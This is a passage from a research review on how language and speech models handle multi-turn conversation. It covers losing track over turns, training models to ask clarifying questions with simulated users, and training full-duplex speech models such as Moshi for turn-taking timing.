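The first version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports that two messages were enough to produce the effect. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the other models. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with what the user asked for. Removing as much randomness from the models' word choice as the software allows still left unreliability of around 30 points.

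Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it got the pieces one by one. Repeating all the earlier pieces in each new message raised the score to 65.3, and a final message that restated everything raised it to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces in a single opening message, 14 points higher than when they were restated at the end of a conversation.

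### What a model's own earlier replies do

Laban and Hayashi attribute the problem partly to the assistant's own earlier turns, in which models answered too soon, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their wrong attempts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute it to a mismatch between what the user intends and how the model interprets it.

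In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of earlier replies on both newer and older models. They used the same six types of task and scored only the final answer, from 0 to 1. Every model still did worse when the instruction came in pieces. Scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

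They then took the finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This recovered only about a seventh of the average loss, so most of the difficulty remained after removing the model's earlier replies, with the user's facts still spread over several messages.

The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. Deleting the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling outside functions and lowered them by 0.133 on writing code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, deleting the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

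Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 failed conversations and let the model continue from there. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements are luck, since a failed conversation may go better on any second attempt. To check this, the researchers also reran 40 Qwen3-14B conversations unedited, and the edited versions still scored 0.085 higher on average. But most single replacements changed nothing, about one in nine made things worse, and how recent a reply was barely predicted its effect. A rule such as "ignore everything but the last two turns" would therefore discard good replies along with bad ones.

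A better repair would find the turn that went wrong. Training can reduce the damage in multi-turn conversations too, but Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, work on a conversation that has already failed. Their method, Loci, treats each exchange as a constraint on what the user might want. If a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m., it rules out the right flight, and everything it proposes afterwards will be wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci gives each earlier constraint a score:

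score of constraint i = total probability of the possible intentions that constraint i rules out

Suppose three flights could explain the rejection. The first has a probability of 0.6 and conflicts only with the assistant's reading of the departure time. The second has a probability of 0.3 and conflicts only with its belief that the user wants a direct flight. The third has a probability of 0.1 and conflicts with both. The departure time scores 0.7 (0.6 + 0.1) and the direct flight scores 0.4 (0.3 + 0.1). The scores can add up to more than 1 because the assistant may have misunderstood more than one constraint. Loci deletes constraints with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

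The researchers tried this on a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked questions in its own words and made its own mistakes. After a first wrong guess, reaching the right answer took an average of 8.1 further interactions with Loci, 20.2 when checking the constraints with the user one by one from latest to earliest, and 41.8 when starting again from scratch. Llama was poor at finding its own errors, and recovery took 41% fewer interactions when Loci chose which constraint to check than when Llama did. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever led the model to misread an exchange may also mislead it when it reviews that exchange.

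Restarting does not always add so many interactions. In a test based on requests for hotels and similar services, where a few direct questions can recover everything the user wants, restarting took 3.2 interactions and Loci took 2.6. Loci also needs a complete list of things the user might want, which is available in a booking system but not in an open-ended chat. It assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout, so it would treat a change of mind as a misunderstanding by the assistant.

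## Training on how the conversation turns out

Preference training could discourage clarifying questions because of the method itself, or because raters usually judge a reply before the user has answered it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have kept the training method the same and changed what the preference labels depend on.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the conversation continue before anyone labels it. In their scheme, several annotators start from the same request but may mean different things by it. Each annotator replies to the model's clarifying question, reads the answer that follows, and checks whether it is the one they wanted. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting labels double-turn preferences. The score of the model's first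 reply is the share of annotators who end up with the answer they expected:

score = (1/k) Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of annotators, yᵢ is the answer annotator i expects, and ŷᵢ is the model's final answer to that annotator. EM is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

The paper's example is a question about football. One user might mean association football and another American football, but GPT-4 and Gemini both answered as if the word had only one meaning.

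| First reply | Association football user | American football user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about association football | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks which sport, then answers both correctly | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Asks which sport, but doesn't know the American football result | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is chosen, as would happen with the question in the last row. A question is therefore chosen only if the model can use the reply.

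Simulated users, rather than people, replied to questions in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues took real Google queries for which annotators had found one or more acceptable answers, and simulated one user for each answer. A meaning that one person in a hundred has in mind therefore counts as much as the most common one.

The researchers first used SFT on examples from GPT-4 to teach three base models to write clarifying questions. Each SFT model then wrote six candidate questions per query, and the researchers ran DPO on pairs of these. They trained two versions on the same pairs. In one, the winner of each pair was the question rated higher by an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. In the other, it was the question with the higher double-turn score. The table gives the F1 scores of the final answers against the annotators' answers.

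| Base model | SFT to answer directly | SFT to ask | DPO, single-turn labels | DPO, double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels did better by 4.4 to 5.6 points, and the labels were the only difference. But every model in the last three columns always asks a question, so this comparison measures how useful the questions are, not how often a model asks them.

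A second experiment let the models choose between asking and answering. After SFT, the three models asked a question on 12%, 40% and 43% of queries. After DPO with double-turn labels, they asked on 56%, 57% and 61%. Preference training can therefore make questions more common. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a matching version with single-turn labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether such labels would have made questions rarer.

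The models were poor at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked about ambiguous queries and answered unambiguous ones 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. The three models' F1 scores were 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6. Picking at random between the model that always answers and the best one that always asks, while asking equally often, would have scored higher, at about 27.7, 31.5 and 28.9.

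The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because they already knew the answer they were supposed to be seeking. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without naming the answer. This may explain why asking helped even when a query had only one answer. On those queries, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked after double-turn training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general, but a person who didn't know the answer couldn't have given such hints.

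### CollabLLM: rewards from simulated futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and include open-ended work such as writing a document. To score a reply, they have the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times and average the rewards of the resulting conversations:

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

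Task success measures how well the result matches a reference, such as a correct solution. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the penalty per token. A judge model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply supplies code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. Another reply asks about these choices first. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness scored the code higher. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. With two turns of lookahead, the question scored much higher than the code.

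Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For SFT and offline DPO, they generated conversations in advance with GPT-4o as the assistant. The SFT model learned to imitate the highest-scoring replies, and the offline DPO model learned to prefer them to lower-scoring ones. They then trained the SFT model further with PPO and the offline DPO model further with online DPO, in both cases using new replies from the model being trained. The table compares these four versions with the starting model, with and without a prompt that encourages questions.

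| Version | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Starting model with prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

On the task measures, SFT did only slightly better than the prompted model. The versions with DPO or PPO mostly gained more, although PPO lost a little of SFT's gain in maths. The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% in task performance is relative, and the best scores are 3 to 4 points above the prompted model's.

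The large rise in interactivity is less informative, because the training rewarded it directly. Under its instructions, the judge gives the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A better test is the comparison with a version that used the same three reward terms but scored each reply without simulating later turns. On the document task, this version did worse on similarity, length and interactivity than the versions that looked ahead, so the benefit of looking ahead doesn't come only from a reward that favours questions.

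After training, the model asked for clarification more often on a new task, including when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues tested the coding version on questions about passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%.

They also had 201 people write a document with CollabLLM, the starting model or the prompted model. The paper reports that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time by 10.4% compared with the starting model. The first figure is the difference between the shares of users who rated their document "very good", which were 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the starting model. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* article reports smaller gains over the better baseline. On scales from 1 to 10, ratings rose by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14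 for the interaction, and users saved 129 seconds. People complained that the prompted model repeated its questions, and one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. Neither baseline had the same extra training with rewards for single replies, so the study supports the training method as a whole but can't show how much looking ahead contributed.

### Having the model write the user's next message

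A model that has learned how its replies affect a conversation might also be better at predicting what the user will say next. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tests this by letting a model answer a question, then adding the chat template's user label so that the model writes the user's next message. A judge model decides whether the message is a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacts to something in the conversation. The judge agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of a sample of messages.

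Across 11 open models, user messages were rarely genuine follow-ups when the software always chose the most probable next token. Qwen 3.5 models usually repeated the original prompt, while OpenAI's open models usually copied the assistant's answer. Larger models were no better. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6% to 96.8% across the Qwen 3.5 family, but at most 1% of the user messages on those problems were genuine follow-ups.

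Shekkizhar and colleagues then applied the CollabLLM recipe to the two-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. They expanded 200 hard maths problems into about 5,000 multi-turn examples and trained one version with SFT and another with PPO. Both kinds of training targeted only the assistant's replies. The last three columns show the share of user messages that were genuine follow-ups.

| Qwen 3.5 2B | GSM8K accuracy | IFBench (following instructions) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | HealthBench (health conversations) |
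|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| SFT | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

The result is further evidence that training on the assistant's turns also changes what a model predicts for the user. The follow-ups counted here are in the user's messages, so the result doesn't show that the assistant asked better questions. The researchers leave open whether a higher score makes a model more useful in conversation.

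Results from one small model can't show whether reinforcement learning generally preserves accuracy better than SFT. Shekkizhar and colleagues call the training study preliminary and suggest that SFT's drop in maths accuracy came from forgetting or overfitting. The SFT version also moved much further from the original model on every measure, so a gentler SFT run might have produced fewer follow-ups and kept more accuracy. Training may mainly have made follow-ups more likely rather than taught the model a new skill, since more random sampling had already raised the original model's follow-up rate on IFBench to 21.7%.

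### Can training close the multi-turn gap?

Laban and Hayashi found that models do much worse when a user reveals a task in pieces than when the user gives the whole task in one message. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether training can fix this.

In *Intent Mismatch*, Liu and colleagues argue that better training alone can't. They divide the problem into understanding what the user intends and carrying it out:

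P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might intend. A capable model can carry out a known intention well, but it can infer the intention only from what the user has written. Users leave things out, and the same words can express several intentions. In those cases the model assumes the user means what an average user would mean, and a larger model only gets better at predicting that average. On this view, the model needs information from outside the conversation, such as a record of how this user usually expresses things.

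Liu and colleagues therefore add a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant. The mediator follows rules that another model derives by comparing failed conversations with successful requests. On four of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7 with the full instruction, 48.5 in conversation without the mediator, and 72.6 with it. The mediator therefore recovered about 55% of the loss for GPT-5.2, and about 60% each for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

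*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) builds on the fact that a model can often solve the same task when all the pieces arrive in one message. SFT first teaches the model to wait or ask while information is missing. In the next stage, a frozen copy of the original model gets all the pieces in one message, while the copy being trained gets them spread over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. Both predict the tokens of the same final answer, and training brings the trained copy's predictions closer to the frozen copy's. This stage needs no raters, reward or stronger model.

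The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model | One message, before training | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

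The trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-message accuracy. The recovery looks more complete by this measure than in the last column, since the models started at 63–69%. Training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy with all the pieces in one message to 52.6%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Self-distillation raised it to 60.0% with prewritten earlier replies and to 71.7% with the model's own. Training with the model's own replies in the history therefore made a large difference, as expected given the mismatch between training conversations and real ones.

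These results contradict the claim that training can't close the gap, at least on this benchmark. By the last turn, the conversation contains every fact in the original instruction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts by then, but say it fails to work out how the user wants to apply them. Yet the printed rules for their mediator apply to any user. One is to collect the values and relationships that the user provided and ignore the assistant's speculation. A model can learn to do this through training, with no record of the user's habits.

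Liu and colleagues also point out that models of different sizes lose a similar proportion of their performance, which they take as evidence of a structural limit. Yet they attribute the similarity to developers training these models on similar data. If so, different training might change the result, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

The argument about missing information still applies earlier in a conversation. If a user has written only "Who won the football final?", the model can't know which final they mean, however it was trained. Training can teach it to ask, and the user's reply then supplies the missing fact. The two papers therefore disagree only if Liu and colleagues meant their limit to cover facts the user has already given.

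Chen and colleagues' test makes waiting easier than it would be in real use. The simulated user always has more to say until the last piece, so a model loses nothing by holding back an answer, whereas a real user may have finished. A missing price in a maths problem is also easier to notice than the ambiguity of "football". The trained models did answer when they had everything. Training reduced the share of conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B still gave no answer after the last piece from 22.2% to 3.3%. In a smaller test, the simulated user stated false values and later corrected them. Accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the false values. This test did not cover users correcting a misunderstanding by the model.

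### Simulated users and real ones

Looking ahead helps only if the simulated conversation resembles a real one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with different simulated users. In most versions, they instructed a larger Qwen model to play the user, sometimes with a persona such as an impatient person. In another, they first fine-tuned the simulator on real users' messages from WildChat. They also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies to real WildChat conversations and scoring each reply immediately.

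They tested the assistants on WildBench, which uses held-out WildChat conversations, and with a second simulator that had not been used to train any of the assistants. For two of the assistants, they also had people write a document while comparing the assistant's replies side by side with the starting model's.

| How the assistant trained | Win rate over starting model, WildBench | Score with the new simulator (out of 100) | Win rate over starting model, people |
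|---|---|---|---|
| With a role-playing simulator | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| With a role-playing simulator and personas | 61.3% | 76.8 | not tested |
| With a simulator fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |
| On single replies in real conversations | 67.9% | 80.9 | not tested |

Judging one reply at a time worked better than looking ahead with a role-playing simulated user, and nearly as well as looking ahead with a more realistic one. WildBench tests only one reply to a fixed conversation, which favours training on single replies, but the ranking was the same in live conversations with the more realistic simulator. Looking ahead with a bad simulator trains the model on user replies that real people wouldn't write.

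The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator but only 72.9 with the one fine-tuned on real users. Testing it only with the simulator it trained with would have hidden this drop. Using a larger model for the fine-tuned simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model for the role-playing simulator didn't.

Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing simulator, but people rated their assistant, CollabLLM, slightly above its baselines. The two studies used different models and rewards. CollabLLM also learned from conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies, so some of its advantage may have come from imitating a stronger model.

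Making a simulated user less forthcoming isn't enough to make it useful for training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training tool-using agents while hiding part of the user's replies from them. Whether the researchers hid information throughout, only some of the time or on a gradual schedule, the agents served uncommunicative users no better than agents trained with full replies. Agents needed the hidden information to earn the reward, so an agent could act sensibly and still fail.

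### Cost and the length of conversations

Simulating how a conversation continues also takes a lot of computation. With CollabLLM's settings, scoring one candidate reply involves three continuations of up to two turns each. Each turn has a user message and an assistant message, so this adds up to 12 messages, plus the judge's scoring, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the reply in one pass. Building the document-editing data, which has 2,303 turns with two candidate replies at each, would take up to about 55,000 simulated messages. Using people instead of the simulator would be slower still, because several people would have to reply to every clarifying question before anyone could label it.

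Rewards for whole conversations can also favour longer ones. Suppose a user would rate each turn of a three-turn conversation 0.8 and each turn of a six-turn conversation 0.6. Adding up the ratings gives 2.4 and 3.6, so the longer conversation gets the higher reward despite being less satisfying. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) avoids this by rewarding the average rating across turns, which would favour the shorter conversation here. Averaging still doesn't penalise extra turns, so a longer conversation with the same average rating would get the same reward.

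Zhang and colleagues' score has a similar gap, because it uses the number of turns only to break ties. Their most accurate models asked a question every time, even when the query had only one answer.

CollabLLM's reward penalises length only up to a limit, which is 2,000 tokens in coding and maths. Beyond that point, another question adds no further penalty and can still raise the interactivity score. Wu and colleagues didn't find that conversations became longer in practice. In maths, the model's average output per conversation fell from 3,400 tokens to 2,370 after online DPO. Their simulated users had a fixed goal and instructions to end the chat once they reached it, so this result is weak evidence about people who would keep talking for as long as the assistant kept asking questions.

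## Turn-taking in speech models

In a typed chat, the user ends a turn by pressing send, and the model ends its turn with an end-of-turn token. Speech has neither signal. Someone who asks "Who won the final" and falls silent may have finished, or may be about to add "on Sunday". A voice assistant has to wait long enough to avoid cutting the user off, but not so long that it seems slow. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré et al., 2024) cites an average gap of 230 milliseconds between turns in human conversation, measured across ten languages.

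The assistant also has to make some decisions in the middle of a turn. While the user is talking, it can say a brief "mm-hm" (a backchannel) to show that it is following without taking the turn. While the assistant is talking, it should continue if the user says "mm-hm" but stop if the user corrects it with something like "no, the women's final".

Many voice assistants avoid these decisions by chaining separate programs. One detects silence, one transcribes the speech, a text model writes the answer, and another program reads it aloud. Only one side can talk at a time. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at once, so it can handle overlapping speech, which Défossez and colleagues put at 10–20% of spoken time in human conversation.

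### Where a turn could pass

Under Sacks and colleagues' rules, the turn can pass at each possible end of a sentence or clause. Nobody else speaks at many of these points, so a recording doesn't show where they were. In *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, Umair and de Ruiter (2026) identified these points with data from an experiment in which 118 people listened to recorded turns and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt they could respond. About 59 people heard each of the 55 turns. Their responses marked 842 of the 5,195 positions after a word, or 16%, as places where the turn could pass.

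To predict these places from the words alone, the researchers had a language model write several continuations after each word and measured how much they differed in meaning:

U = −(1/K) Σᵤ ln Σᵥ exp(Sᵤᵥ / τ)

K is the number of continuations, Sᵤᵥ is the similarity between continuations u and v, and τ is a scaling constant. With two continuations and τ = 1, U is −1.69 if they mean the same thing and −1.31 if they are unrelated. The method predicts a possible change of speaker wherever U rises or falls unusually sharply compared with its changes over the preceding words.

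This worked substantially better than prompting text models to pick out the places directly, and better than fine-tuning text models for the task. A language model's predictions therefore seem to contain information about turn-taking that direct questions don't elicit. Umair and de Ruiter compared methods rather than checkpoints, so their result doesn't show whether a particular training stage causes the weakness.

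Text models also seldom produce backchannels. In *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025) observed that a pretrained Llama 3 8B generated hardly any backchannels or fillers such as "um". After they fine-tuned models on transcribed English and Japanese conversations, the output more closely resembled human talk. This before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning, but a model can learn from written transcripts which of these words people use without learning their split-second timing.

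### Moshi, stage by stage

Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, is a full-duplex model whose training is unusually well documented. Every 80 milliseconds, it takes in a slice of the user's audio and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence, along with a text token for the words it is speaking. When it has no new word to say, the text token is padding. Moshi stops speaking by producing padding and resumes by producing a word, so it needs no end-of-turn token.

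Moshi is also trained without the usual loss mask. The loss covers the user's audio as well as Moshi's own, so the model learns to predict what the user will do. In use, the user's real audio replaces that prediction.

| Stage | Data | What the data offer |
|---|---|---|
| Text pretraining | 2.1 trillion tokens | Language and knowledge, but no timing |
| Audio pretraining | 7 million hours, with all speakers in one stream | Speech, but no separate roles |
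| Simulated two-stream training | The same audio, with software separating one speaker from the rest | Talking as one person while hearing others |
| Two-channel conversations | Fisher, 2,000 hours of phone calls with a channel for each speaker | Real overlaps, interruptions and silences |
| Instruction tuning | Over 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation | The role and voice of an assistant |

Défossez and colleagues added the phone calls because the simulated conversations had no overlapping speech and the inactive speaker was perfectly silent. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) likewise treats time-aligned, two-channel dialogue as the only kind of data that directly teaches full-duplex behaviour. The argument is sensible, but the Moshi paper doesn't test it by training a model without the phone calls, and it doesn't report timing scores for each training stage.

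For instruction tuning, the team had a language model write scripts with short turns and backchannels. A speech generator trained on 170 hours of two-channel conversation then voiced both sides, so the timing in these examples is also synthetic. In some scripts, the user's question contains misspelt words, and Moshi asks the user to repeat or clarify it. All of Moshi's lines use one actor's voice. In later tests, Moshi's voice stayed closer to its own earlier speech than to the other speaker's in 98.7% of segments, which the team attributes to instruction tuning.

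The paper reports scores by stage only for language. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the text model scored 54.3, the model after audio pretraining 49.8, and the model after all the later stages 49.7. Almost all of the loss of knowledge therefore happened during audio pretraining, not while the model was learning to converse. On a test of telling real spoken words from invented ones, however, the score fell from 72.6 to 63.0 over the later stages.

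To check Moshi's timing, the researchers gave it 1,000 ten-second excerpts from Fisher and had it continue both sides of each call. The figures below are in seconds, and each row covers about a minute of conversation. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

| | Speech | Silence within one person's talk | Silence between speakers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.1 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
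| Moshi, temperature 1.0 | 50.8 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Moshi, temperature 0.8 | 35.1 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 1.2 |

At temperature 1.0, the totals are close to the human ones, though they don't measure whether the silences fall in the right places. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 more than doubles the silence without changing the model's weights. Long silences in a finished system may therefore come from a sampling setting rather than from training.

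### Preference pairs for timing

Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, added a preference stage to the instruction-tuned Moshi and compared the model before and after, which isolates the effect of that stage. They let many users talk to Moshi about anything they liked, transcribed the conversations, and had a language model flag bad replies, without any person comparing the responses.

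When a reply was false or unsafe, the language model wrote a better one, which became the preferred response. Other pairs corrected Moshi's timing. When Moshi had interrupted the user, the preferred response began after the user had finished and kept the original words if they were adequate. When Moshi had failed to answer, the silence was the rejected response and an answer from the language model was the preferred one. Because language models judge timestamps unreliably, the team also used a program to detect both timing faults.

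The training used a version of DPO that divides each response's score by its length, and applied it only to Moshi's text tokens. These include padding tokens, so the training also affects when Moshi talks. In the table, replay length is the number of words Moshi produces before it reaches 20 padding tokens, so it rises when Moshi talks faster or for longer.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Question answering | Safety | Replay length |
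|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Moshi after instruction tuning) | 0 | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Final mixture | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

The pairs about silence improved the content of Moshi's answers more than the pairs about content did. They were the most numerous, and their preferred responses were complete answers from a stronger model, so the model learned more than timing from them. They also quadrupled the replay length. In each of these pairs, speech is preferred to silence, and none penalises talking too much. The final mixture contained fewer of them, but the replay length was still about two and a half times the original. For live use, the team also had to boost the padding to slow the model down.

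Annotators then rated transcripts of 99 conversations with each model. In conversations of about 30 seconds, they rated the trained model higher for coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer ones, they still rated it higher for engagement, but the other results were mixed. The study is better evidence that preference training improved the content of Moshi's speech than that it improved the timing, because transcripts omit most of the important information about timing and the main results don't count interruptions or measure response delay.

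### Rewards for timing

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) measured timing directly in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*. They argue that SFT teaches timing poorly because the loss scores one token at a time, while an interruption depends on many tokens together. Suppose a user pauses for about a second, or 12 of Moshi's steps, and the model has a 5% chance of starting to talk at each step. The chance that it interrupts is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Cutting the chance per step to 2.2% would halve the interruptions but lower the loss at each step by only 0.03.

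Reinforcement learning can reward the whole outcome. In one study, researchers took short segments of recorded human conversations, had Moshi respond to one side, and scored its timing with a program. Moshi lost the reward if it said anything substantial during a pause. After the user finished or interrupted, it earned more for responding sooner. Backchannels earned a reward if they came at nearly the same time as the human listener's. A language model also scored the content of full replies, so that Moshi couldn't earn a high reward by responding quickly with nonsense.

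The table compares Moshi before and after this training on segments from Fisher.

| Full-Duplex-Bench test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the turn during a pause, synthetic speech | 44.5% | 22.6% |
| Takes the turn during a pause, real conversations | 52.8% | 41.7% |
| Takes the turn where a backchannel would do | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Takes the turn when the user has finished | 73.9% | 96.6% |
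| Delay in responding to an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.46 s |

This is the clearest evidence that a particular stage changes spoken turn-taking. However, the rewards closely match what the benchmark measures, which favours the trained model. Moshi also still interrupted during two in five real pauses. It had already been trained on Fisher during SFT, so the new gains probably came from the training method rather than from new kinds of conversation. Alternatively, the synthetic conversations in instruction tuning may have weakened its timing, which reinforcement learning then restored. Testing the checkpoint from before instruction tuning could distinguish between these explanations.

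### What finished systems can do

People also adapt their turn-taking to the situation. A tutor may interrupt a mistake at once, while a counsellor mostly listens. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six full-duplex systems could adapt in this way when instructed. The instructions were to interrupt when something specific happened, backchannel at certain cues, listen silently, acknowledge a user's correction and adjust, or continue through a user's "mm-hm". The table shows how often each system complied, according to a judge model.

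| System | Overall | Interrupt | Backchannel | Listen | Acknowledge | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 64.4% | 5.8% | 50.0% | 72.4% | 86.3% | 71.7% |
| PersonaPlex | 47.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 35.8% | 90.0% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 46.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 90.7% | 5.4% | 94.2% |
| MiniCPM-o | 36.4% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 59.6% | 5.4% | 97.5% |
| Moshi | 21.1% | 11.7% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 88.3% |
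| Freeze-Omni | 10.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.6% | 40.0% |

People chose the right action in 89.6% of cases, but their task was easier because they picked from a list when prompted. The systems often said something suitable too late, such as "I see" after the user had finished.

Some of the high scores reflect the models' default behavior more than instruction following. MiniCPM-o nearly always kept talking through an "mm-hm", but it also kept talking through most corrections. Moshi had the best score for interrupting, but it scored 9.2% on the same cases without the instruction. The main exception is Gemini's backchannel score, which rose from 7.5% to 50.0% with the instruction.

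These results describe finished systems, which differ in far more than one training stage. The closest comparison is between Moshi and PersonaPlex, a model based on Moshi that also accepts a written prompt and a sample voice (*PersonaPlex*, 2026). PersonaPlex listened silently far more often than Moshi, and most of that advantage remained without the instruction (60.9% against 10.9%). Tang and colleagues credit PersonaPlex's additional training. That is plausible, but the prompts and the training data changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

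A newer benchmark, *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), also checks what a system does after it has acted at the right moment. For instance, a model that signals uncertainty with a backchannel should then ask a relevant question. The 14 models tested, on conversations drawn partly from real recordings, performed unevenly across eight kinds of action, and their follow-through was weak.

A well-timed reply doesn't help if the model missed a crucial word. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the part of a recording that contained the answer to a question with silence or noise, then checked whether seven audio models asked about what was missing. A specific request for clarification scored 100, a general refusal such as "I don't know" 50, and anything else 0. On short conversational questions, Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% correctly when the recording was usable and averaged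 a score of 63.0 when it wasn't. On longer and acoustically harder recordings, those figures fell to 65.7% and 11.2. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 1.0 and 5.4 on the two sets of unusable recordings.

Because refusals earn half marks, these averages overstate how often the models asked. GPT-4o could have scored its 25.4 on the conversational questions just by refusing about half of them. The test also covers only finished models and leaves out Moshi, whose instruction tuning included examples of asking the user to repeat.

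## How developers separate the stages in published pipelines

Much of the evidence about individual stages comes from a few open models, because most developers publish only the finished model. How much outsiders can learn from a pipeline depends on which stages it has, their order, the data each one uses, and whether the developer releases or scores the checkpoint after each stage.

### Three earlier designs

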